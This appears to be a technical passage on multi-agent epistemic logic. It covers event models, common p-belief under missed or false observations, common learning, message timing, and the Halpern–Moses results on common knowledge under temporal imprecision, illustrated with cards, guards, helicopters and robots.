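A procedure called product update combines the event model with the agents' earlier uncertainty. It pairs each situation *w* with every event *e* that could occur in it. In the new situation (*w*, *e*), an agent cannot rule out (*w*′, *e*′) if two things are true:

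- In *w*, the agent could not rule out *w*′.
- During *e*, the agent could not rule out *e*′.

A card lies face down between Ann and Bob. They mutually believe that it is either red or white and that neither of them knows which. It is in fact red.

If someone turns the card face up in front of both players, the possible events are "both see red" and "both see white", which both players can tell apart. If the card is red, only the red card is possible for either of them after the update, so they mutually believe that it is red.

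If Ann peeks at the card while Bob watches, the possible events are "Ann sees red" and "Ann sees white". Ann can tell these events apart but Bob cannot, so he learns that she knows whether the card is red without learning its colour himself. Ioerger's "whether" value captures the same distinction.

If Ann secretly peeks at a red card, the event model must include two events, "Ann sees red" and "nothing happens". Bob considers only the second possible. The update produces one situation where Ann has seen the red card and two where nobody has looked, with the card red in one and white in the other. Bob considers only the last two possible, so he has ruled out the actual situation.

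| Event | Ann's beliefs | Bob's beliefs | What they mutually believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card turned face up | The card is red | The card is red | The card is red |
| Ann peeks in view of Bob | The card is red, and Bob does not know this | Ann knows the colour | Ann knows the colour and Bob does not |
| Ann peeks in secret | The card is red, and Bob thinks nobody has looked | Neither of them knows the colour | Bob does not know the colour |

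The secret peek also ends a mutual belief. Before it, the players mutually believed that neither of them knew the colour. Ann no longer believes this, but Bob thinks they both still do.

An agent can become unsure what a teammate knows just because the teammate had a chance to look. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob knows that he and Ann each hold a red card. He puts his card face down and leaves the room. When he returns, he cannot tell whether Ann has looked at it. Even if she has not, he no longer knows whether she knows its colour, although his beliefs about the cards themselves are unchanged.

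The escort is in a similar position after destroying the radar. An event model for the helicopters has three events: the transport sees the explosion, the transport misses it, and there is no explosion. The escort cannot tell the first two apart, and the transport cannot tell the last two apart. If both pilots start out knowing that the radar is standing, the product update yields exactly the situations Seen, Missed and Standing.

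### Writing down who observes an event

*An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015) sorts agents into three classes to avoid the tedium of drawing a new event model for every position they might be in. Full observers know that an action has occurred and what its outcome was. Partial observers know only that it has occurred. Oblivious agents do not know that it has occurred. Bob is a full observer when someone turns over the card, a partial observer when he watches Ann peek, and oblivious when she peeks in secret.

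In the related languages described in *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (2020), a programmer can state the conditions under which an agent observes an action or is merely aware of it. Agents are oblivious unless the programmer states otherwise. These conditions work like ψ in Ioerger's relation, but apply to actions instead of facts.

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) attaches the conditions for seeing an action directly to the event model. In one example, a father wants to wrap his daughter's birthday present without her finding out. Anyone in the same place sees him wrap it, while anyone elsewhere believes nothing has happened. If his daughter is at home, a planner can work out that he should wrap the present at the post office.

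These methods still assume that agents know much about what the others can see. In *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*, full and partial observers know which class every agent belongs to. In their card examples, Baltag and colleagues assume that what each player can see and hear is public. To model the guards with hidden cameras, one would have to add events in which one guard sees the break-in and the other has no camera.

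Event models can also make planning very hard. Bolander reports that no algorithm can decide in every case whether any plan would bring about a desired state of knowledge, even with only two agents and goals that do not mention common knowledge. The problem becomes decidable if event preconditions concern only facts about the world, not what the agents know.

*Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) describes a planner that does not use event models. Each agent has a function that picks out the part of the world it can see. An agent keeps believing the last value it saw until it sees evidence of a change. The planner finds the full mutual belief by repeatedly computing what the members believe about each other's beliefs until further steps add nothing new.

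In one example, a box contains the number 2. One agent looks inside and steps away. A hidden agent then reduces the number to 1, and a second agent looks. The first and second agents see each other look, but neither can see what the other sees. The first believes the number is 2, the second believes it is 1, and each assumes that the other agrees. Both assumptions are wrong, but the two agents still mutually believe that the number is less than 3.

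## When an observation can be missed

An agent can often tell whether a teammate was in a position to see an event, but not whether the teammate noticed it. A pilot may be looking down at the instruments when the radar explodes. The detection probability *q* is the chance that a given agent notices an event that has occurred. Suppose for now that agents notice events independently of each other and never see an event that did not happen.

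If *q* is less than 1, watching the event cannot give the team mutual belief in it. Suppose Ines and Omar, the guards with the hidden cameras, now know all about each other's equipment, but each camera occasionally freezes. A burglar breaks in and both guards see it. But Ines cannot rule out that Omar's camera was frozen, so she does not believe that he knows about the burglar, and the second level of belief fails.

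Better cameras would not change this, because belief in the strict sense is all or nothing and Ines cannot rule out even a one-in-a-million camera failure. But guards with nearly perfect cameras are surely better placed than guards whose cameras fail half the time, and a graded version of mutual belief can express that difference.

### Common p-belief

The usual graded version comes from Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. An agent *p*-believes an event *E* if it gives *E* a probability of at least *p*, given everything it has observed. Let Bᵖ*E* be the event that everyone in the group *p*-believes *E*. Then *E* is common *p*-belief if every one of these holds:

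Bᵖ*E*, Bᵖ(Bᵖ*E*), Bᵖ(Bᵖ(Bᵖ*E*)) and so on without end

For example, if a break-in is common 0.9-belief, both guards are at least 90 percent sure that it happened, at least 90 percent sure that they are both at least 90 percent sure of that, and so on.

There is also a graded version of a public event. An event *F* is *p*-evident if everyone *p*-believes it whenever it occurs:

*F* ⊆ Bᵖ*F*

Monderer and Samet's theorem links the two ideas. An event *E* is common *p*-belief in a given situation exactly when some *p*-evident event *F* is occurring there and

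*F* ⊆ Bᵖ*E*

which means that everyone *p*-believes *E* whenever *F* occurs. This saves checking an endless list of levels, because finding one suitable *F* is enough.

Oyama (2018), in *Review on Common Beliefs*, proves the theorem in a few lines. The proof of one direction is the same as for public events, with "*p*-believes" in place of "knows". The argument still works because an agent that gives *F* a probability of at least *p* also gives at least *p* to anything *F* implies.

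In the other direction, *F* can be the event that *E* is common *p*-belief, but only if that event is *p*-evident. This condition is not obviously met, because someone can be 90 percent sure of each of two things and only 80 percent sure of both. The levels of common *p*-belief avoid this problem because each level implies the one below it, as Kajii and Morris (1997) show in *Common p-Belief*. An agent that assigns every level a probability of at least *p* therefore assigns at least *p* to all of them together. Kajii and Morris extend the theorem to agents with a continuous range of possible observations, such as an exact distance reading.

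Common *p*-belief is a good approximation to common knowledge in at least one respect. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some fact are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. Monderer and Samet showed that if the current probabilities are only common *p*-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). In *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996), Neeman halved this limit to 1 − *p* and gave an example that reaches it. At *p* = 0.95, two teammates' probabilities can differ by at most five percentage points.

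### Independent misses

Suppose *n* agents are watching for an event, and let *A* be the event that all *n* have seen it. The derivation that follows, like the other calculated figures below without a cited source, is this report's own.

1. An agent that has seen the event is certain that it happened.
2. It gives each of the other *n* − 1 agents a probability *q* of having seen it too. Their chances are independent, so it gives *A* a probability of *q*ⁿ⁻¹.
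3. Whenever *A* occurs, every agent is in this position. *A* is therefore *p*-evident for every *p* up to *q*ⁿ⁻¹.
4. Everyone is also certain of the original event whenever *A* occurs. By the theorem, the event is then common *p*-belief for every *p* up to *q*ⁿ⁻¹.

For any higher *p*, the event is not common *p*-belief if an agent that saw nothing gives it a probability below *p*. Everyone then *p*-believes the event only if everyone has seen it, which is *A*. But even an agent that has seen the event gives *A* a probability of only *q*ⁿ⁻¹, which is less than *p*, so no agent *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes the event.

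For *q* = 0.9, the results are:

| Number of agents | Highest *p* when all have seen the event | Chance that all see it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Ten agents can all see an event that each had a 90 percent chance of noticing and still lack common 0.4-belief that it happened. For a team to reach common 0.9-belief, each agent needs a 90 percent chance of noticing the event if there are two agents, and nearly 99 percent if there are ten.

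The condition about agents that saw nothing matters when the event was already likely. If its prior probability was 95 percent, an agent with *q* = 0.9 that saw nothing still believes it with probability of about 66 percent. Everyone is then at least 65 percent sure of the event whatever they have seen, and everyone knows this, so the event is common 0.65-belief even if nobody saw it. If the prior probability was 50 percent, an agent that saw nothing believes the event with probability of about 9 percent, so the condition holds for any *p* above about 0.09.

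When agents have different detection probabilities, each agent's confidence that all the others saw the event is the product of the others' probabilities. The agent with the best sensor is the least confident, because its product leaves out the highest probability. In the helicopter example, the escort knows that it destroyed the radar, and the transport sees the explosion with probability *q*, which Pynadath and Tambe vary in their experiment. If the transport sees the explosion, it is certain that the escort knows the radar is destroyed, but the escort assigns only probability *q* to the transport knowing. The destruction of the radar is then common *p*-belief for *p* up to *q*, provided that a transport that saw nothing would assign it a probability below *p*.

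### Misses that happen together

The derivation uses independence only in step 2. Without independence, the highest *p* is

Pr(all the others saw it | I saw it)

Awaya and Krishna (2025) prove a more general result in *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs*, in which agents may look several times. The result here is the case in which they look once.

Suppose fog covers the radar site 30 percent of the time and hides any explosion there from every agent, while in clear weather every agent sees it. Each agent then detects only 70 percent of explosions. But an agent that sees one knows that the weather is clear, so it also knows that all its teammates saw the explosion. The highest *p* is therefore 1 for a team of any size, and "the radar exploded in clear weather" is a public event, like the daytime explosion discussed earlier.

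If each agent instead independently misses 30 percent of explosions, two agents that both saw one have common *p*-belief that it happened only for *p* up to 0.7. For ten agents, the limit is 0.04.

Many real cases probably fall in between. For example, fog might hide the site from everyone 20 percent of the time, while in clear weather each agent independently has an 87.5 percent chance of seeing an explosion. Each agent's overall chance of seeing an explosion is again 70 percent.

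| Number of agents | Independent misses | Some shared fog, some independent misses | Shared fog only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1 |

Testing each agent's sensor separately would give the same 70 percent in all three cases. Finding out how much mutual belief a sighting can support requires testing the sensors together and recording how often they miss the same events.

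When agents' misses are independent, at least one of ten is almost certain to see the explosion, but if fog blocks everyone's view at once, the whole team misses it 30 percent of the time. Designers can give robots different kinds of sensors to make it more likely that at least one notices an event, but this can also make a robot that notices less sure that the others did.

### False sightings

So far, an agent that saw the event could be certain that it happened. Suppose instead that each guard's camera has an alarm that goes off 90 percent of the time if there is a burglar and 5 percent of the time if there is not. The probability of a burglar is 50 percent, and the alarms are independent given whether there is one.

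When Ines's alarm goes off, she is about 95 percent sure that there is a burglar and about 86 percent sure that Omar's alarm has gone off too. If both alarms go off, the break-in is common *p*-belief for *p* up to about 86 percent. A guard whose alarm stays silent thinks the chance of a break-in is about 10 percent, so *p* must be above that for the alarms to make a difference. Likewise, when sightings can be false, Awaya and Krishna's general result needs the extra condition that a single sighting is convincing enough on its own.

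Both alarms can also go off when the warehouse is empty, which happens 0.25 percent of the time. The guards then have common 0.85-belief that there is a burglar, although there isn't one. Their common belief is false, much like that of the clean children whose father told them that one of them was muddy.

If the false alarms have a common cause, the guards are surer of each other's beliefs but are wrong together more often. Suppose a power surge sets off both alarms 5 percent of the time when the warehouse is empty, and there are no other false alarms. Each alarm is as reliable as before, but one alarm is now better evidence that the other has gone off, so the highest *p* rises from about 0.86 to about 0.91. The guards also share a false belief in 5 percent of the cases with no burglar, twenty times as often as before.

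If the chance of a break-in is a more realistic 1 percent and false alarms are again independent, a guard who hears one alarm is only about 15 percent sure there is a burglar. Someone who heard both alarms would be about 77 percent sure. Each guard hears only one, so the break-in cannot be common *p*-belief for any *p* much above 0.15, even though the guards' combined evidence makes it likely.

### Looking more than once

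Many events have lasting effects. A pilot who missed a radar's explosion, for example, may still notice the wreckage. Whether further looks bring the team closer to mutual belief depends on what the agents know about each other's opportunities to look.

In a simple case, everyone knows that the escort will destroy the radar at noon or not at all. Starting at noon, every agent looks at the site once a minute, and their clocks agree. If the radar is gone, each look reveals this with probability *q*, independently of every other look by any agent. There are no false sightings. After *T* looks, an agent has seen the wreckage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ. The same argument as before gives the highest *p* once all the agents have seen it:

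[1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ]ⁿ⁻¹

For *q* = 0.7, the values are:

| Looks | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Five looks can take a team of ten from almost no common belief to common 0.97-belief. The known start time and shared clock matter because each agent must know how many looks its teammates have had, and must know that they know this about each other.

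The highest *p* for which the agents have common *p*-belief stays below 1 after any finite number of looks, so the team still lacks strict mutual belief. But the agents can reach common *p*-belief for any *p* below 1 by looking enough times.

Repeated looks help only if each one gives the agent a new chance to see what it missed. If there is a 10 percent chance that a hill permanently blocks the transport's view, then just by waiting, the escort can never become more than 90 percent sure that the transport has seen the wreckage.

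Looking again has a less obvious effect when misses are partly shared. Awaya and Krishna compare two pairs of agents who each have an 80 percent chance of seeing the event on any one look. The first pair's observations are independent. In the second pair, an agent that sees the event believes there is a 90 percent chance that its partner saw it on the same look, while an agent that misses it puts that chance at only 40 percent.

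| Looks | Highest *p*, independent pair | Highest *p*, correlated pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The correlated pair does better than the independent pair with one look but worse with two, because an agent may see the event on one look and miss it on the other. In the correlated pair, this agent thinks its partner had a 10 percent chance of missing the event on the look where the agent saw it, and a 60 percent chance on the look where the agent missed it. The chance that the partner missed it both times is therefore 6 percent, so the agent is only 94 percent sure that its partner saw the event at all. In the independent pair, the chance of a miss is 20 percent on each look, so the agent is 96 percent sure.

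In the correlated pair, two agents that have each seen the event twice do not have common 0.95-belief in it, even though each is 99 percent sure that the other saw it at least once. An agent with only one sighting is not sure enough of its partner, so the event is never common 0.95-belief when either agent has seen it only once. Common 0.95-belief would therefore require both agents to have two sightings, but an agent with two sightings is only 81 percent sure that its partner also has two. Awaya and Krishna call this an infection argument, because one agent's doubt spreads to agents that have seen more.

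With only two possible observations per look, as here, they prove that the least confident agent among those that have seen the event sets the limit for the whole team, and that after enough looks, the less correlated observations always allow a higher *p*. The second result does not apply to perfectly shared observations, as with only shared fog, because an agent that sees the event knows that everyone else does too.

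### Common learning

When sightings can be false, an agent can no longer rely on a single one. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, a guard who checks an empty warehouse 50 times has a 92 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The guard can do better by counting alarms, because the alarm should go off on about 90 percent of checks if there is a burglar and about 5 percent if there is not. Each guard can become almost certain of the truth this way, but that alone does not show that the truth is close to common knowledge.

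Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2008), in *Common Learning*, prove that it is, under certain conditions. In their model, two agents receive a series of private signals about an unknown fact that does not change. The agents commonly learn the fact if, for every *p* below 1, there is a time after which it is common *p*-belief with probability greater than *p*. The theorem guarantees this if three conditions hold:

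- Each agent would eventually learn the fact from its own signals.
- Given the fact, the signals in each period are independent of those in other periods and follow the same probabilities.
- Each agent has only finitely many possible signals.

The two agents' signals within a single period may be correlated in any way.

The survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains two easy cases. If the signals are public, both agents always have the same beliefs, and everyone knows this. If the agents' signals are independent, an agent that knows the fact learns nothing more about its partner's signals from its own. It can then rely on its partner having had enough time to learn.

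Correlated signals are harder to handle because an agent with an unusual run of signals might expect its partner to have had an even more unusual run and drawn the wrong conclusion. Cripps and colleagues prove that this does not happen when the set of signals is finite. If one agent's signals have roughly the frequencies that the true fact would produce, that agent expects its partner's frequencies to be even closer to what that fact would produce.

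Cripps (2024), in *Common Identification and Common Learning*, gives a numerical example. Two agents each receive a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and their signals match three-quarters of the time. Suppose one agent has received 0 on 56 percent of its looks, six points more than expected. It expects its partner to have received 0 on

0.56 × 3/4 + 0.44 × 1/4 = 0.53

of its looks, which is only three points too many. After enough looks, chance variation around this estimate is small. An agent whose frequencies are close to the right ones is then almost certain that its partner's are too. The event that both agents' frequencies are close to the right ones is therefore *p*-evident, even for *p* close to 1, and it also makes both agents almost certain of the fact.

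This argument can fail if there are infinitely many possible signals. Cripps and colleagues show this with a counterexample based on Ariel Rubinstein's email game, in which two players automatically confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. Neither player knows whether its last message arrived, and this doubt affects every higher level of belief. In the counterexample, both agents learn the fact but never commonly learn it. A digital sensor has finitely many readings, so it meets the theorem's finiteness condition, but the theorem does not establish how long common learning will take.

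The agents also need signals that can distinguish the possibilities. Cripps (2024) works out what any number of agents commonly learn when they cannot identify every state, assuming that any pair of signals can occur together. To adapt his example, suppose a burglar is in one of four rooms, and Ines and Omar each watch through a noisy camera. However long they watch, Ines cannot tell room 1 from room 2, and Omar cannot tell room 1 from room 3. If the burglar is in room 3, Ines learns this, and Omar learns that the burglar is in room 1 or room 3. Both therefore learn that the burglar is not in room 2.

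But Omar considers it possible that the burglar is in room 1, and in that case Ines could not rule out room 2. The guards therefore do not commonly learn that the burglar is not in room 2. They commonly learn only that he is not in room 4.

The theorem also requires signals to be independent over time. *Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence* (2011), by Cripps, Ely and colleagues, shows that its conclusion can fail without this. In their example, applied to the guards, both screens are blank at first. Either screen may come on first, at a random time, and the other comes on exactly a minute later. From then on, the pictures gradually reveal whether there has been a break-in.

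Each guard eventually learns the truth. But if Ines's screen came on after ten minutes, she knows only that Omar's came on after nine or eleven. If the blank period has a 10 percent chance of ending each minute, she puts the probability of eleven at about 47 percent. If Omar's screen came on after eleven, he would give a similar probability to hers having come on after twelve. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to a guard whose screen is still blank and who has learned nothing. So the truth does not become common *p*-belief when *p* is high, however long the guards watch. According to Cripps and colleagues, common learning can return, under some further assumptions, if a public signal keeps revealing the stage the process has reached.

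### How a message can undo common learning

Agents might try to remove such doubts by telling each other what they have seen. But Steiner and Stewart (2011), in *Communication, timing, and common learning*, found that messages that do not include the time they were sent can prevent common learning that would have happened without communication.

An example in their 2010 discussion paper fits the helicopters well. The escort knows from noon whether the radar is gone. The transport learns this when it first gets a clear view of the site, at some random time after noon. Suppose the chance of getting that view is 10 percent in each minute. After 44 minutes, the escort can be 99 percent sure that the transport has had its clear view. If the radar is gone and the transport has seen this by then, the radar's destruction is common 0.99-belief, although neither helicopter has sent a message.

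Now suppose that the transport automatically radios "I have seen the site" as soon as it gets a clear view. The message arrives one or two minutes later, with equal probability, and does not include the time it was sent. Both pilots know how this works. With these numbers, Steiner and Stewart's argument shows that the destruction of the radar will never be common *p*-belief for any *p* above about 0.53.

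Suppose the transport sees the site at 12:10 and its message arrives at 12:11. The transport considers arrival at 12:11 and 12:12 equally likely. If the message arrived at 12:12, the escort would think there was a 47 percent chance that the transport had not seen the site until 12:11. A transport that saw the site at 12:11 would think its message might arrive at 12:13. Each time these two steps are repeated, the possible sighting moves a minute later. Eventually they lead to a case where the transport has not yet seen the site and does not know whether the radar is gone.

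The damage occurs even if no message arrives. Because the escort expects a message, it takes silence as evidence that the transport has not seen the site. With these numbers, an escort that has heard nothing is still about 85 percent sure of this after several hours. Without the agreement to send a message, silence would not have been evidence either way, and the escort would have become more confident over time that the transport had seen the site.

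A less reliable radio can therefore be better for common learning. If there is a fixed chance that the message never arrives, the escort eventually attributes the silence to a lost message and becomes confident that the transport has seen the site. Steiner and Stewart show that common learning still occurs in this case. It also occurs if messages are slow enough compared with how quickly the transport is likely to get a clear view.

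A simpler remedy is for the transport to include the time in its message. The escort then knows when the transport saw the site, and both know that the message takes no more than two minutes. Steiner and Stewart prove that dated messages preserve common learning if the number of messages has a fixed limit and every message eventually arrives. But if the agents keep confirming each other's messages forever and long delays are likely enough, even dated messages can prevent common learning.

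*Common Knowledge, Regained* disputes that the undated message does this much harm. It proposes a looser definition of common knowledge, based on what the sender knows when sending and what the receiver knows when receiving, even if these moments differ. Under that definition, the helicopters gain common knowledge from the undated message because it is certain to arrive.

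## When teammates notice the event at different times

The helicopters' undated message caused trouble because neither pilot could tell exactly when the other had learned something. The same problem arises when two cameras register an event a few milliseconds apart, even if neither can miss it. Common knowledge has to begin for everyone at the same instant, and real sensors seldom register an event at exactly the same time.

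Members of a group must gain common knowledge simultaneously because, as shown earlier, common knowledge is itself a public event, so everyone in the group knows about it whenever it holds. If a fact becomes common knowledge at noon, every member's information must change at noon. A member whose information changed a second early would know that the fact was common knowledge while the others did not, which is impossible.

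### Alice and Bob

Fagin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which Alice sends Bob a single message. It is common knowledge that the channel never loses a message and always delivers it within ε units of time. The message does not include the time Alice sent it.

In a simpler version by Halpern and Moses, the message arrives either immediately or exactly ε later. Suppose ε is one second and Alice sends the message at noon.

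1. At 12:00:01, Alice knows that Bob has the message.
2. When the message reaches Bob, he cannot rule out that Alice has only just sent it. He has to wait another second before he knows that Alice knows he has it.
3. Alice cannot rule out that the message took a full second to arrive, in which case Bob's wait lasts until 12:00:02. Only then does Alice know that Bob knows that she knows he has it.

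Each further "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another second. If *AB* stands for that phrase and Alice sends the message at time *t*, then

(*AB*)ᵏ (the message was sent) first holds at time *t* + *k*ε

By one o'clock, 3,600 of these pairs of levels hold. But the hierarchy is infinite, so the message never becomes common knowledge. A faster channel does not help, because infinitely many levels would remain even if ε were a nanosecond and Alice and Bob gained a billion pairs every second.

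As with the helicopters' message, every two steps of doubt move the possible sending time later, until they reach a situation where Alice has not yet sent the message.

Even with perfectly synchronized clocks, Alice and Bob need the message to state when it was sent before the sending can become common knowledge. Suppose delivery takes either no time or one second, and Alice writes "I am sending this at noon". At 12:00:01 by their shared clock, both know that any message sent at noon has arrived. The sending becomes common knowledge at that moment, although Alice still cannot tell how long delivery took.

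Halpern and Moses point out that delay alone does not prevent common knowledge. If every message took exactly one second and this was common knowledge, even an undated message would become common knowledge one second after Alice sent it.

### Two cameras and one flash

Suppose two robots are watching for a flash that could come at any moment. Neither camera can miss it, but each takes either 20 or 30 milliseconds to register it, and the lag varies unpredictably. The robots' clocks agree perfectly.

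When the first robot registers the flash, it cannot rule out that its own lag was 20 milliseconds and its partner's is 30, in which case the partner will register the flash 10 milliseconds later. A robot that registered the flash at that later time could not rule out that its partner would register it another 10 milliseconds after that. One second after the flash, about a hundred of these steps lead to a situation in which there has been no flash. The robots therefore never have common knowledge of it.

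The robots cannot date the flash the way Alice dated her message. A camera can timestamp each frame, but the timestamp gives the time the camera registered the flash, which is an unknown lag after the flash itself. The robots could date the flash if flashes could come only at known times, such as exactly on the minute. Both robots would then have registered the flash by 30 milliseconds past the minute, and this would be common knowledge.

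Yannai Gonczarowski and Yoram Moses note in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that human perception, like that of the robots, has small, uncertain delays. On a fine enough timescale, two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal do not gain common knowledge of it. Internet delays likewise prevent any new idea from becoming common knowledge during a video meeting.

### Temporal imprecision

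Halpern and Moses turned these examples into a general theorem about systems with temporal imprecision, meaning uncertainty, however small, about when a teammate receives the same information. Fagin and colleagues give a version in which time advances in small steps. Take any run of the system and any step *m*. The system has temporal imprecision if, in any group of two or more agents, there are two agents *i* and *j* for which another run is possible that contains a moment when

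- *i* has the information it had at step *m* of the first run, and
- *j* has the information it had at step *m* + 1 of the first run.

In such a system, no fact becomes common knowledge during a run unless it was common knowledge at the start. The proof shifts one agent by a step relative to the other:

1. Suppose that φ is not common knowledge at step *m* but is common knowledge at step *m* + 1.
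2. Go to the moment in the other run when *i* has its information from step *m* and *j* has its information from step *m* + 1.
3. At step *m* + 1, *j* knew that φ was common knowledge. It has the same information now, so it knows this now, and φ must be common knowledge.
4. Then *i* must know this too. But *i* has the same information as at step *m*, when φ was not common knowledge, so it cannot know it.

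This contradiction shows that φ cannot become common knowledge from one step to the next, so it cannot become common knowledge at any later time. The same argument shows that common knowledge cannot be lost, so an observation model that was common knowledge when the team set out remains so.

Halpern and Moses show how to build a shifted twin for every run if there is some uncertainty about when each agent starts and how long messages take. In the twin, one agent starts slightly later and its clock is behind by the same amount. Messages to this agent take that much longer, and messages from it take that much less time. The agent has the same experiences slightly later, and the others receive everything at the same times as before, so nobody can detect the shift. For robots that also use cameras, the shifted agent's camera lag would have to be longer by the same amount.

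More messages do not remove the uncertainty. Gonczarowski and Moses consider two agents who write to each other forever. In one history, Alice's messages take one unit of time and Bob's take two, and in another the times are reversed. A message and its reply take three units in both histories, so the agents can learn the length of the round trip but never how long each message takes. This is enough to prevent any new common knowledge.

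Halpern and Moses also prove that agents cannot gain new common knowledge from messages that may take arbitrarily long to arrive. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) gives an independent proof.

### The Halpern–Moses paradox

Halpern and Moses showed that agents who are certain to act at the same instant, as in the coordinated attack problem, need common knowledge that they are acting. Their second result seems to imply that no real team can have such knowledge. Yet people make agreements and computers coordinate all the time. This conflict is known as the Halpern–Moses paradox.

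Economists have found a similar problem in coordination games. In *Coordination, timing and common knowledge*, Morris (2014) compares games in which players move at different times with games in which they move together but have different information. The differences in timing play a very similar role to the differences in information.

Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, suggest that the paradox depends on treating "public" and "commonly known at every level" as the same thing. They prefer David Lewis's account, in which a public fact requires only reasons to believe. A robot can have good reason to believe that its partner registered the flash even if it can't rule out that the partner missed it. This explains why the flash seems public, but it doesn't solve the problem for two robots that must move in the same millisecond.

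### Treating time more coarsely

Whether agents gain common knowledge depends partly on how finely a model divides time. In a model of the muddy children puzzle that advances in rounds, all the children hear their father's announcement in the first round, so it becomes common knowledge. The announcement doesn't become common knowledge in a model that advances in milliseconds, because the children hear it at slightly different times.

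Fagin and colleagues propose a test for when the coarser model is good enough. The designer writes a specification of what the agents must do, then checks that the finer model also satisfies it.

In their example, each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process anything that someone says. The specification requires each child to say yes if she knows whether she is muddy, and no otherwise. A child who sees *k* muddy faces can meet it by answering no to the first *k* questions and yes after that. This works in both models, as long as the father waits for all the answers before asking again and no child hears another's answer before giving her own. The coarse model is therefore adequate for this specification. It would be inadequate if the children also had to answer at exactly the same instant, because they can do so in the coarse model but not in reality.

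The robots can safely treat the flash as simultaneous only if their task tolerates the difference in when they notice it. If each must brake within a second of the flash, a difference of 10 milliseconds is harmless. But if they are holding a beam that will fall unless they release it in the same millisecond, they can drop it while following a plan that is correct in a model where they all notice the flash at once.

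The theorem is about knowledge, so it doesn't rule out mutual belief. Suppose each robot's software assumes that both cameras register a flash at the same instant. The first robot to register the flash immediately concludes that they mutually believe there was a flash. This conclusion is wrong for up to 10 milliseconds, until the second robot registers the flash and draws the same conclusion. From then on they do have mutual belief, although it is based on a slightly false assumption about timing.

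Halpern and Moses describe a similar arrangement for messages. They compare the interval of error to the short period when the sites of a database have recorded different transactions. Agents that act during the interval of error may fail to coordinate.

They call such an assumption internally consistent if no agent ever gets information that contradicts it. More precisely, there must be a set of runs in which the assumption is true, and anything an agent could experience in any run must also be something it could experience in a run from this set. The robots meet this condition if they never compare the times they registered the flash. If they exchange time-stamped frames, they may discover that they registered it 10 milliseconds apart.

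### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Another response is to ask for less than simultaneous knowledge. Common knowledge of φ is the least demanding state *X* that satisfies

*X* ≡ E(φ and *X*)

In other words, *X* holds exactly when everyone knows both φ and *X*. Halpern and Moses obtain weaker states by replacing "everyone knows" with a looser condition:

| State | When each agent has to know φ and *X* | What it allows |
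|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | At some moment in an interval of length ε that includes the present | Actions at most ε apart |
| Eventual common knowledge | At some moment in the run | Actions that everyone takes sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | When the agent's own clock reads *T* | Actions at time *T* on each agent's clock |

The two robots have ε-common knowledge of the flash, with ε equal to 10 milliseconds, because they always register it within 10 milliseconds of each other. If Alice's message is certain to arrive within a second, she and Bob have ε-common knowledge with ε equal to one second. They can act within a second of each other if Alice acts when she sends the message and Bob acts when he receives it.

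ε-common knowledge of φ implies only that φ is true at some moment no more than ε away. If a light goes out during the interval, everyone may know at one moment that it is on and at a later moment that it is off, so the agents can have ε-common knowledge of both facts at once. This problem does not arise for facts that stay true, such as that the radar exploded at noon.

Messages with no limit on their delays can produce eventual common knowledge if they are certain to arrive, but they cannot produce ε-common knowledge. Even when they are certain to arrive, a team may wait a very long time for its last member to learn of the event.

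Neither state helps much when messages can get lost. Halpern and Moses prove that if a fact never reaches one of these states in a run where no messages arrive, it cannot reach that state in a matching run where some do. Suppose two agents confirm each other's messages forever over an unreliable link, and by luck every message arrives. Each finite level of knowledge eventually holds, but the agents never have eventual common knowledge. The definition of *X* therefore requires more than reaching each level in turn.

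Timestamped common knowledge suits teams whose clocks differ slightly. Suppose two robots' clocks differ by at most δ and messages take at most ε to arrive. One robot sends the message "It is now *t* on my clock, and this will reach you by *t* + ε + δ on both our clocks." When each robot's clock reads *t* + ε + δ, that robot knows that the other will have the message when the other's clock reads that time. The two clocks may reach that reading at different moments.

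The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on the clocks. If they always agree, it is ordinary common knowledge. If they are always within ε of each other, it implies ε-common knowledge. If the only guarantee is that every clock reaches *T* at some point, it implies eventual common knowledge. Halpern and Moses consider timestamped common knowledge a natural fit for computer protocols that work in phases, where "the end of phase 3" can serve as the time even if machines reach it at different moments.

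### Common knowledge tied to events

Gonczarowski and Moses's looser definition of common knowledge, which the helicopters' undated message satisfied, can apply to any event that is local to an agent, such as its camera registering a flash, as well as to sending and receiving messages. For example, when Alice sends her message, she knows that Bob will know, when he receives it, that she knew this when she sent it, and so on through every level.

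Formally, let ψᵢ be a local event for agent *i*. The basic condition, written Kᵢ@ψᵢ φ, has two parts:

- ψᵢ occurs at some time in the history.
- Whenever it occurs, *i* knows φ.

"Everyone knows" now means that this condition holds for every agent, and common knowledge means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. When nobody's knowledge changes over time, the new definition is equivalent to the old one.

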